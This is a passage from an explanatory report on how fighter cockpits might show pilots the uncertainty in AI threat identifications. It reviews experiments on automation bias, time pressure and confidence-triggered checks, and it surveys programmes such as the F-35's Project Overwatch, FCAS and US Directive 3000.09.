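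In a cockpit, the pilot might mark a contact as hostile. If the classifier agreed, the display would show nothing new. If the classifier put a high probability on "friendly", the display would show the conflict and the evidence, such as a planned friendly flight on the same route.

Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested a critiquing system on a task that also involves working out an identity from several clues. Medical technologists in a blood bank have to identify the antibodies in a patient's blood, because the wrong donor blood can cause a dangerous reaction. One group solved four cases with the system, and another solved them with no decision support. The first group misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases (p < 0.000005).

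The result is strong evidence that the system helped compared with no aid. It doesn't show that criticism works better than giving technologists the computer's answer at the start, and a cockpit designer has to choose between those two approaches. Blood-bank work also leaves more time to reconsider than air combat does.

The approach suits a pilot who already has a provisional identification, perhaps from a briefing or a controller. It keeps the AI's call from becoming the first anchor, and it interrupts less often than a prompt on every contact. Suppose there are two possible answers, the pilot is right 80% of the time, the classifier is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 contacts, they will on average:

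- agree on the right answer for 72 and on the wrong answer for 2
- disagree on 26, with the classifier right on 18 of those and the pilot right on 8

The pilot therefore sees 26 objections instead of 100 prompts. A pilot who gives in to every objection gets 90 answers right, the same as following the classifier blindly, and one who ignores them all gets 80. To do better than the classifier alone, the pilot has to treat an objection as a reason to check, and be able to find out whether the classifier's answer or their own is right.

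Attachment to a first answer is a bigger problem here than elsewhere, because pilots get every objection after they have made up their minds. The radiologists who answered first were in nearly the same position, and they kept their own answer in 95% of disagreements. An objection that cites specific evidence might be harder to dismiss than a red triangle, but the blood-bank comparison doesn't test this.

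The lack of an objection can also mislead the pilot. In the example, the pilot is right 97% of the time when no objection appears, but only because the pilot's and classifier's errors are independent. If both treat a missing IFF reply as a sign of hostility, they will make the same mistake and no objection will appear. There may also be no objection because the classifier has too little data to judge the contact. A display would need to distinguish "no conflict found" from "not enough data to check", or the pilot could mistake a lack of data for agreement.

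## How many seconds do these techniques cost, and how many does a pilot have?

In experiments, most of these techniques added between zero and about 15 seconds to a decision, though some designs forced people to wait 30 seconds. A pilot who finds a contact early probably has time for that. Once the contact is in missile range, 10 seconds may be too long, and a pilot with a missile on the way has almost no time to check anything. Hurried people also tend to rely more on an AI's advice, so the techniques may be most useful when pilots have the least time to use them.

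### Turning seconds into distance

Two aircraft flying straight at each other at 300 metres a second each close at 600 metres a second, so they get 6 km closer while a pilot thinks for 10 seconds. How much that matters depends on how far away the contact is. The missile ranges and speeds below are invented, because real ones vary with altitude, speed and manoeuvre, and air forces keep many of them secret.

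Suppose the radar picks up a contact 74 km (40 nautical miles) ahead, and the pilot's missiles reach 40 km. The pilot then has 57 seconds before a shot is possible. A 10-second check does not delay the shot if the pilot finishes it before the contact comes into range.

If the opponent's missiles reach 34 km, the pilot has 10 seconds to fire before coming within range of return fire. A check that starts when the contact reaches 40 km uses all of that time. The pilot could turn side-on to the contact, which halves the closing speed, but a radar in the fighter's nose might then lose the contact and stop gathering evidence about it.

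An incoming missile leaves even less time. A missile detected 20 km away and flying at 1,000 metres a second arrives in about 15 seconds if the fighter keeps flying toward it, or about 29 seconds if the fighter is flying directly away. Turning around uses some of those extra seconds, so a pilot who spends 10 seconds checking the warning has lost much of the time available to escape.

Even an early check takes a long time when there are several contacts. At 14 seconds per contact, checking eight takes 112 seconds, and an aircraft first seen at 74 km would pass the fighter after 123 seconds.

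There is little public evidence on how such delays affect real fights. Thirtyacre, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, found that a delay in the control link changes the geometry of a dogfight much as slow decision-making does. This supports treating delay as a real disadvantage, but the finding concerns combat within visual range, not the time a pilot needs to identify a distant contact.

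### Hurried experts and the AI's estimate

Time pressure increased experts' dependence on AI advice in a medical experiment. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half the images in each round, they had a 10-second countdown.

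The researchers measured the weight each expert gave to the advice:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{|\text{final} - \text{own}|}{|\text{final} - \text{AI}| + |\text{final} - \text{own}|}$$

A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means the expert adopted its estimate. The average weight rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). This is a small change. An expert who estimated 30% and then saw the AI's estimate of 50% would end at 39.6% with the lower weight and 40.8% with the higher one.

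The countdown did not make harmful changes of mind more common. In each condition, an expert who had been on the correct side of a clinical threshold followed the AI to the wrong side in 19 of 280 decisions. The average error in those cases was larger with the countdown (28 percentage points, compared with 19 without it), but the cases were so few and varied so much that the difference could be due to chance.

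Some of the extra reliance was probably sensible. Without the AI, the countdown raised the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points, and people should give more weight to a second opinion when their own estimates are worse. The measure may also exaggerate the change. If hurried estimates vary more from one occasion to the next, an expert's final answer will be further from the earlier one even when the AI had no influence. The formula counts some of that movement as reliance.

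Time pressure may even weaken some biases. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), another analysis of the same experiment, looked at cases where the AI's estimate was close to an expert's own mistaken one. This agreement made experts more likely to go along with the AI, which the researchers treat as confirmation bias, but the link seemed weaker under time pressure.

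Earlier studies conflict on whether time pressure makes people rely more or less on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a 2008 experiment in which they relied on it more and a 2022 experiment in which they relied on it less. The order in which people saw the AI's answer and formed their own might explain part of the conflict, because a hurried person may stick with whichever came first.

### Answering first against the clock

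Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested both orders in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. In their main experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes choosing medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying logical rules to the symptoms. Some saw the AI's recommendation and a short explanation immediately, while others answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's input. Half the participants had a 60-second countdown for each puzzle. They could go over it, but the numbers turned red.

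The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one the remaining 20%. The score below gives half a point for a second-best choice. "Followed poor advice" means people chose the AI's medicine when it wasn't the best one.

| | Time per puzzle | Score | Followed poor advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No countdown, advice at once | 76 s | 0.77 | 41% |
| No countdown, answer first | 79 s | 0.79 | 36% |
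| Countdown, advice at once | 41 s | 0.74 | 59% |
| Countdown, answer first | 55 s | 0.76 | 44% |

Answering before seeing the advice added 3 seconds without the countdown, a difference that could be due to chance, and 14 seconds with it. The countdown most likely widened the gap because hurried people who saw the advice immediately saved time by accepting it. A test without time pressure would therefore underestimate how much time the step adds in a cockpit. It would also underestimate the benefit, since answering first reduced how often people followed poor advice by 15 points with the countdown and by only 5 without it.

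Under time pressure, people who answered before seeing the advice spent a third longer on each puzzle than people who saw it immediately, but their scores were about the same. At those average speeds, someone would finish about 22 puzzles in 20 minutes when answering first and 29 when shown the advice immediately. The slower pace matters more to a pilot with many contacts to sort than to one deciding about a single shot.

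The extra time helped some people more than others. In a group that saw a mixture of designs, Swaroop and colleagues separately analyzed the half of participants who followed poor advice most often. On hard puzzles under time pressure, these people scored about 55% when the advice came at once and 70% when they answered first. The other half scored about the same either way but took longer when they answered first. Instructors might therefore be able to use a training simulator to identify pilots who would benefit from answering first, though the researchers call this analysis exploratory.

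Habits formed under time pressure may also last. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the countdown appeared in alternate five-minute blocks. After working against the countdown, participants kept up a similar pace in later blocks without it. Pilots who always train in a hurry might likewise skip checks when they have time for them.

### Measured time costs

Showing uncertainty can slow people down even when they don't have to do anything extra. In *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure (2020)*, 34 people without relevant expertise chose one of six possible helicopter landing sites on a map of mountain slopes. Marking the areas where the slope data were unreliable added an average of 2.2 seconds to each decision. People with no time limit took about 4 seconds longer, while people with a 25-second limit took hardly any longer. The researchers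 left out the roughly 10% of decisions that the time-limited group didn't finish in time, which may hide some of the delay.

The marks didn't change accuracy, but they made people more willing to choose a site with a gentler slope that was further from the person in need of rescue.

This table gives the time each technique added compared with a simpler display or immediate advice.

| Technique | Added time per decision | People and task | Not measured |
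|---|---|---|---|
| Graded alert, middle stage | 3.1 and 3.5 s in two experiments, no significant difference in two others | Student pilots watching traffic | Identifying a contact |
| Confidence label | No significant difference | Students choosing vehicles, 25 s limit | Shorter limits |
| Uncertainty marked on a map | About 4 s without a limit, almost none with one | Lay people choosing landing sites | Trained pilots |
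| Prediction set | No consistent difference | Online participants, no limit | Use under time pressure |
| Evidence for every answer | No clear difference in total time | Online participants judging house prices | Decisions made in seconds |
| Answer first | 3 s without a countdown, 14 s with one | Online participants solving puzzles | Experts under time pressure |
| Forced wait | 10 or 30 s, set by the researchers | Online participants | Waits of a few seconds |

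The fighter pilots who classified objects took longer with either aided display than with text alone, but none of these experiments measured the delay for a threat call in a fighter cockpit.

### Giving doubtful calls more time

If a pilot can't check every call, one option is to spend the available time on the calls most likely to be wrong. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, developed and tested a version of this idea. With two possible answers, a person who sees an AI's call is right in two situations:

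$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{AI right})\,P(\text{agree} \mid \text{AI right}) + P(\text{AI wrong})\,P(\text{disagree} \mid \text{AI wrong})$$

More time should make people more willing to disagree with the AI. That raises the chance that they reject a wrong call, but it may lower the chance that they accept a correct one. The researchers therefore propose giving the most time to low-confidence calls and the least to high-confidence ones. They prove that this is the best way to divide a fixed amount of time, but the proof assumes that extra time never reduces accuracy on low-confidence calls and never improves it on high-confidence ones.

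The researchers first tested whether more time helps people reject an AI's wrong predictions. Forty-seven online participants predicted whether students would pass a class, with the AI's prediction visible from the start. The researchers said the AI was 85% accurate and planted eight wrong predictions in cases people should have been able to judge. Participants rejected 48% of these wrong predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the other cases, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time, however long they had.

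This fits the idea that people need time to move away from an anchor. But the experiment had no group that made the same judgments without the AI at each time limit, so part of the improvement may have come from having more time to read the student's details.

The main experiment had 479 participants and 40 cases. The AI's confidence was below 75% in half of the cases and at or above 75% in the rest. To give people something to add, the researchers let them see three useful facts about each student that the AI lacked. One group worked without the AI, with 25 seconds per case. The other four averaged 17.5 seconds per case and differed in how they spent it:

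| How the group's time was divided | Right when the AI was wrong at low confidence | Right overall |
|---|---|---|
| Equal time for every case | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| 10 or 25 s at random | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| 25 s at low confidence, 10 s at high | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown as the reason | 43.8% | 61.9% |

Giving participants more time for low-confidence calls made almost no difference unless they were also told why they had it. Adding that explanation, a label of "low" or "high" confidence, produced the 6-point gain. The experiment didn't test whether the label would have worked as well with equal time for every case.

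The gain applied only to cases where the AI was both unsure and wrong, about a quarter of the total. Overall accuracy barely changed, and people without the AI also scored 61.9%. On the cases where the AI was unsure and wrong, people without it were right 61.8% of the time. Seeing the AI's answer still lowered accuracy on those cases by about 18 points, even with extra time and an explanation.

Participants who got more time when the AI was less certain, but weren't told why, agreed with it on 84% of high-confidence cases, compared with 88% in the groups with equal or random time. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that these participants came to distrust the AI because they spent most of their time on its least certain predictions. If a cockpit display asks pilots to check only doubtful calls, it should probably tell them that it is asking because the call is doubtful.

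### When a check is worth the delay

Whether a check pays depends on how often the AI is wrong, what the check changes and what the delay costs. Let $p$ be the chance that the call is wrong, $c$ the share of wrong calls that the check catches, and $r$ the share of right calls that the pilot wrongly rejects because of it. Let $L_e$ be the loss from acting on a wrong call, $L_m$ the loss from rejecting a right one, and $D$ the cost of the delay. The check is worthwhile when

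$$p\,c\,L_e > (1-p)\,r\,L_m + D$$

Suppose the check catches 40% of wrong calls and leads the pilot to reject 5% of right ones. Acting on a wrong "hostile" call does 10 units of harm, and rejecting a right one does 5. If the call has a 10% chance of being wrong, the check prevents 0.1 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.4 units of harm and causes 0.9 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.225, so it helps overall only if the delay does less than 0.175 units of harm. If the chance of error is only 2%, the check prevents 0.08 units and causes 0.245, so it does more harm than good even if it takes no time.

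On these figures, a check would break even at an error chance of about 6% if delay did no harm. The break-even chance is higher for a less effective check. It would be about 12% if forcing had the effect measured in the meal experiment, and about 20% if it had the effect measured in the X-ray experiment.

The three situations then differ in the harm from delay, $D$. For a contact found early, $D$ may be close to zero. If the contact is in missile range and each second of delay does 0.02 units of harm, the 0.175 units would offset about 9 seconds, but answering first took 14 seconds under time pressure. Those 14 seconds would do 0.28 units of harm, so the step would be worthwhile only if the call had at least a 12.5% chance of being wrong.

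A pilot can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop checking. In the first experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, each extra second helped people reject about one more percentage point of the planted errors. At that rate, with the losses above, another second of checking reduces the expected loss by 0.1$p$ units. If the delay adds 0.02 units of loss, another second is worthwhile only while $p$, the chance of error, is above 20%.

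Whether a pilot should check a missile warning before acting depends on the planned response. If the response is to turn away, reacting to a false warning might mean a loss of 1 unit in position, while ignoring a real missile might mean a loss of 100. With the same catch and rejection rates, checking first is worthwhile only if the warning is more than 93% likely to be false, so the pilot should turn first and check later. But if the response is to shoot at the contact, as the Patriot crew did, a mistake can kill a friendly crew. If that loss is also 100, checking first is worthwhile once the chance of error passes 11%, not counting any harm from delay.

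### Using confidence to trigger checks

If a classifier is well calibrated, the chance that its call is wrong is 1 minus its confidence. Under the rule, with the original figures and no harm from delay, the display should ask for a check whenever confidence is below 94%. This threshold falls to 87.5% if the delay does 0.28 units of harm and to about 71% if it does 1 unit, so fewer calls justify a check when the pilot has less time.

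People may also be better at catching the AI's errors when its confidence is low. In the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, people working without the AI were right in 61.8% of the cases it got wrong with low confidence, but in only 29.8% of those it got wrong with high confidence. This strengthens the case for checking at low confidence, although these people had facts that the AI lacked, and a pilot may not.

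The trigger fails when the classifier is confident and wrong. The Air Force's targeting program reported 90% confidence but was right about 25% of the time. If the rule takes the 90% at face value, it allows 0.175 units for delay. With the true error rate of about 75%, it would allow about 2.9, nearly 17 times as much. If the program had shown 95%, the rule would have skipped the check.

A milder version of this happened in the experiment. The "high-confidence" predictions were right only 70% of the time, although the AI's stated confidence was at least 75% on each. Allocating time by confidence therefore gave people the least time on about 6 of the AI's 16 wrong predictions, which were also the ones they found hardest to catch on their own.

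Rastogi and colleagues recommend keeping some minimum time even for high-confidence calls, in case the confidence is poorly calibrated. A display could also trigger a check for reasons that don't depend on the classifier's confidence, such as an incomplete IFF query or a sensor the classifier wasn't tested with. In the Tornado shootdown, a trigger based on the missing Mode 1 query would have prompted a check even if the classifier had reported 99% confidence that the aircraft was a missile.

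## What do fighter programmes and weapons rules say about showing doubt to the pilot?

Fighter programmes have published very little about showing doubt to the pilot, and the main US rule on autonomy in weapons doesn't require systems to show it. The rule requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, and a single red "hostile" symbol could meet that requirement. An F-35 pilot has seen an AI's identification in flight, but it isn't clear from public accounts whether the display included the AI's confidence or any alternative identities.

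### The AI identification in the F-35

Lockheed Martin (2026) announced Project Overwatch on 23 February, after a test flight at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The company's machine-learning model identified emitters (sources of radio signals, such as radars). The company says the model "resolved ID ambiguities among emitters", presumably by choosing between sources that could have sent the same signal.

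Lockheed Martin's stated aim was to help pilots decide faster. The company argues that they don't have time to combine data themselves in combat, and says the model shortened their decision time. Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* reports that the company paid for the project itself rather than under an Air Force contract.

According to a company spokesperson cited in *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses* (Trevithick, 2026), the new identification appears the same way as the current system's, and the pilot in the test saw information from both systems.

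| | What Lockheed Martin has stated | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | The model identified radio emitters | Whether any of them were on aircraft |
| Display | It looks like the current system's, and the pilot saw both | Whether it showed confidence, grades or alternatives |
| Accuracy | The model resolved ambiguities | How often it was right, and on how many emitters |
| Speed | Pilots decided faster | By how much, and whether they checked less |
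| Updates | Engineers retrained the model within minutes | How they tested it before the next flight |

Showing the pilot both systems' answers could reveal doubt without a confidence percentage. If the old system left a radar unidentified and the new one identified it, the pilot would know the identification came only from the AI. This works only if the pilot can tell which system gave each answer, and a production version might merge them. Agreement between the systems could also mislead the pilot, because a deceptive signal might fool both.

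Trevithick describes a case from 2022 or early 2023 in which such an aid might have helped. F-35 pilots patrolling near NATO's eastern border knew from intelligence reports where a Russian SA-20 air-defence system was, but the jet didn't identify it. Their commander thought the SA-20 might be using a mode its operators normally reserve for war. The F-35 flagged the signal, and troops on the ground updated the jet's data. A model that identified the SA-20 immediately would have saved time, but a mistake would have given the pilots a false identification instead of the unidentified signal they got from the older software.

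A shorter decision time isn't evidence of a better decision. In the puzzle experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, the fastest group also followed bad advice most often. To show that Overwatch improves judgment, testers would have to include some wrong identifications and count how many the pilots caught.

Fast retraining creates another problem for a confidence display, because engineers may have only a few recordings of a new emitter. Even if the retrained model correctly identified 20 out of 20 independent test recordings, its true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. A pilot would therefore have little reason to believe a "99%" shown beside the new emitter's name. Recordings from a single flight would be even weaker evidence, since they share the same conditions.

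### A European simulation for target recognition

European governments planned the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) to replace aircraft such as the Eurofighter from 2040. In 2019, Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, set up an expert panel in Germany to propose ethical and legal limits for the project's technology. Its members include the defence and foreign ministries, universities and think tanks.

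Researchers also built the Ethical AI Demonstrator, a simulation of target recognition. In the scenario that FCAS Forum's *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (2021) describes, an uncrewed aircraft flies ahead of the main force to find an SA-22, a Russian vehicle armed with anti-aircraft missiles and guns. Software looks for the vehicle in simulated video, and the interface shows the software's classifications with explanations. The operator has to assess as many tracks as possible in a limited time.

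Unlike most other published interface research, this work is about identification. But the operator can compare the software's answer with a picture of the vehicle, which a pilot looking at a distant radar contact usually can't do. Even a picture may not be enough to identify the vehicle, since FCAS Forum warns in earlier slides that a cover may hide the SA-22's weapons.

The same slides give the time from target acquisition to firing as about four to six seconds, so an aircraft within the SA-22's range would have no time for a step like answering first. The operator would need to identify the vehicle before it acquired the aircraft.

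The operator's assessment could serve as an independent check, but a high number of reviewed tracks wouldn't show that it did, because an operator who accepted every classification after a glance would review the most tracks.

The demonstrator's published aims are mainly to give people experience with AI. In Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence*, chief scientist Wolfgang Koch says the team lets the pilot experience real AI, with explanations, in a simulated targeting cycle. Grohs and Koch (2023), in *Ethics by Design für FCAS*, say the demonstrator is meant to show ethically relevant requirements and familiarise users with AI. They list uncertainty, blind spots and deception among the problems technical assistance has to deal with.

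Letting pilots try an interface doesn't show whether it improves their decisions. That would require comparing how many wrong classifications operators catch with and without the explanations, and it is unclear whether anyone has done this. Bert van Heukelom, whose company worked with Fraunhofer FKIE, says that operators need a proper display to understand and accept the AI's recommendations. Understanding the recommendations would help operators, but accepting more of them would help only if they were correct. In the air-combat experiments described earlier, participants failed to spot incorrect explanations of a threat.

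### A helmet that filters information

Less is public about the Global Combat Air Programme, the joint fighter project of Britain, Italy and Japan. It is unknown whether its cockpit will show the software's confidence in an identification.

BAE Systems, a partner in that programme, presented a prototype helmet display called Project Intuity at the Farnborough Airshow in July 2026. Sampson (2026) reports in *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen* that the company didn't say whether the prototype belongs to a particular programme or when it might enter service. It may therefore not be the new fighter's helmet.

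Intuity projects information from several sources onto the visor, and BAE expects pilots to use it while commanding drones. A company manager says it will work by "filtering and presenting the most important information clearly". Filtering could reduce the clutter that makes uncertainty displays hard to read, but it could also leave out the uncertainty, such as the 27% chance that contact A in the first example is a friendly fighter.

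One way to set the filter is to keep any information that could change the pilot's decision. With the 80% firing threshold from the earlier example, the filter should keep the other identities visible whenever their combined probability reaches 20%. BAE hasn't explained publicly how Intuity decides what is important.

### Interfaces that explain automation and plans

Researchers at Saab and Linköping University in Sweden have worked on fighter automation that explains its own behaviour. In *A Human Factors Approach to Self-Explanatory Automation for Fighter Aircraft*, Bergsten, Lundberg and Alfredson argue that pilots may not understand what complex automation is doing, or why, when its workings are hidden. They propose testing design principles in simulations of critical situations, such as the loss of a data link or the handover of a task.

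Linköping University's *Self-Explanatory Automation for Fighter Aircraft* describes the project as in its first stage, which is to model intent so that crewed and uncrewed aircraft can work together better. This work doesn't address the identity of a contact. An explanation such as "turning left to keep the data link" gives the pilot the reason for an aircraft's manoeuvre, but doesn't help the pilot judge whether a radar return is an airliner. The fighter-pilot experiment with sensor graphs is much closer to that problem.

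One interface designed for fighter pilots shows percentages and alternatives, but for mission plans rather than threat calls. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, presents a design for managing several drones from the cockpit. Software proposes plans, and the pilot compares them side by side. Each plan has an expected success rate and figures for risk and for how well it meets the mission's objectives. Icons turn yellow or red when something needs attention, and the pilot can click them for more detail.

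In one example, the pilot is directing an attack on an airfield when an air-defence system appears near the runway. The current plan's success rate drops, and the software offers plans A and B. Seeing two plans should make it easier to question the first one, much as a second possible identity for a contact gives the pilot something to check. Unlike a contact's identity, though, the best plan depends partly on what the pilot wants, such as whether to accept more danger to the drones to hit more targets.

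In the paper's illustration, 60% compliance with objectives and 80% risk give a success rate of 40%. Ernst and colleagues say that the rate is the sum of the two measures, but the figures fit an average of 60% and the 20% left after subtracting the risk from 100%. If the software calculates it this way, the rate is a score and not the chance that the mission will succeed, since a plan with full compliance and 100% risk would still get 50%.

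Even an accurate success rate can hide doubt about what a contact is. Suppose a plan has a 40% chance of success if the air-defence system near the runway is real and a 90% chance if it is a decoy. If the software is 70% sure that it is real, the overall chance is

$$0.7 \times 40\% + 0.3 \times 90\% = 55\%$$

A pilot who sees only "55%" can't tell that checking the site would raise the figure to 90% or lower it to 40%. The interface's map symbols show each asset's identification, but the paper doesn't state whether they also show how certain that identification is.

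Ernst and colleagues involved several fighter pilots in the design and list an evaluation with fighter pilots as the next step. In earlier simulations of the same display approach, airline and drone pilots could accurately spot abnormal system states. Those results are encouraging for monitoring drones but give little evidence about whether pilots would catch a wrong identification.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

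The main US policy in this area is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It covers crewed armed aircraft as well as drones. It classes a weapon system as "semi-autonomous" if software identifies possible targets but an operator selects the ones to attack. A fighter with AI threat calls would probably qualify.

The directive sets three requirements for the interface. A display with one symbol and no sign of doubt could meet all of them on a literal reading:

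| Requirement | How a single-symbol display could meet it |
|---|---|
| Trained operators can readily understand it | Pilots learn that red means hostile and that they must authorise a shot |
| It gives transparent feedback on system status | A light shows that the classifier and its sensors are working |
| It has clear procedures for turning functions on and off | A switch turns the classifier off |

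The directive doesn't mention confidence figures or alternative identities. It requires that "relevant personnel" be able to examine and explain the technologies and data sources, but those people could be engineers or investigators working after a flight.

The directive arguably implies more. Its interface requirements are meant to let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions" about attacking targets, and a pilot who can't tell a 62% call from a 97% call is poorly informed. The military services must also design systems to minimise failures, and the directive lists "faulty human-machine interaction" as a possible cause. If a simulator trial found that pilots shot more friendly aircraft with a single symbol than with a graded one, testers could use these clauses to demand a change. Without such evidence, designers can't tell from the clauses which display to build.

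The directive also requires training in a system's limitations under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. This training could teach pilots that a classifier often fails on unfamiliar radar modes, but not which of its calls on a given flight are likely to be wrong. The confidence graph in the icing simulator did show pilots when that system was likely to be wrong.

Some fully autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials, who must verify before fielding that the interface has been shown to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". Semi-autonomous systems don't need this review, so a cockpit system that makes threat calls could enter service without it, though the services would still have to follow the general interface requirements.

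### Rules under revision

These clauses may soon change or may already have changed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by early September) and to review it every year after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists the January 2023 version as the latest.

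Michael Horowitz, who ran the survey experiments on automation bias with Kahn, worked on the directive's last revision as a Pentagon official. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he says he trusts the military to put reliability first. But even a reliable classifier makes some wrong calls, and the West Point cadets followed some of the wrong advice they received. NOTUS also reports that a Senate bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill doesn't explain what that judgment would involve, so it wouldn't settle what the pilot should see.

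US targeting doctrine may make it more important to show pilots doubt. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an unpublished revision from April 2026, in which the Pentagon envisions a move from systems where a person starts an action to ones where AI starts it and a person monitors. If the system fires unless the pilot intervenes, a pilot who overlooks the doubt about a call lets the shot go ahead, whereas no missile is fired if the pilot has to authorise the shot and does nothing.

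Projects don't always follow existing guidelines either. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that GAO questioned officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, although some projects were at an early stage. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Without monitoring, people may not notice when a classifier's confidence figures stop matching its accuracy.
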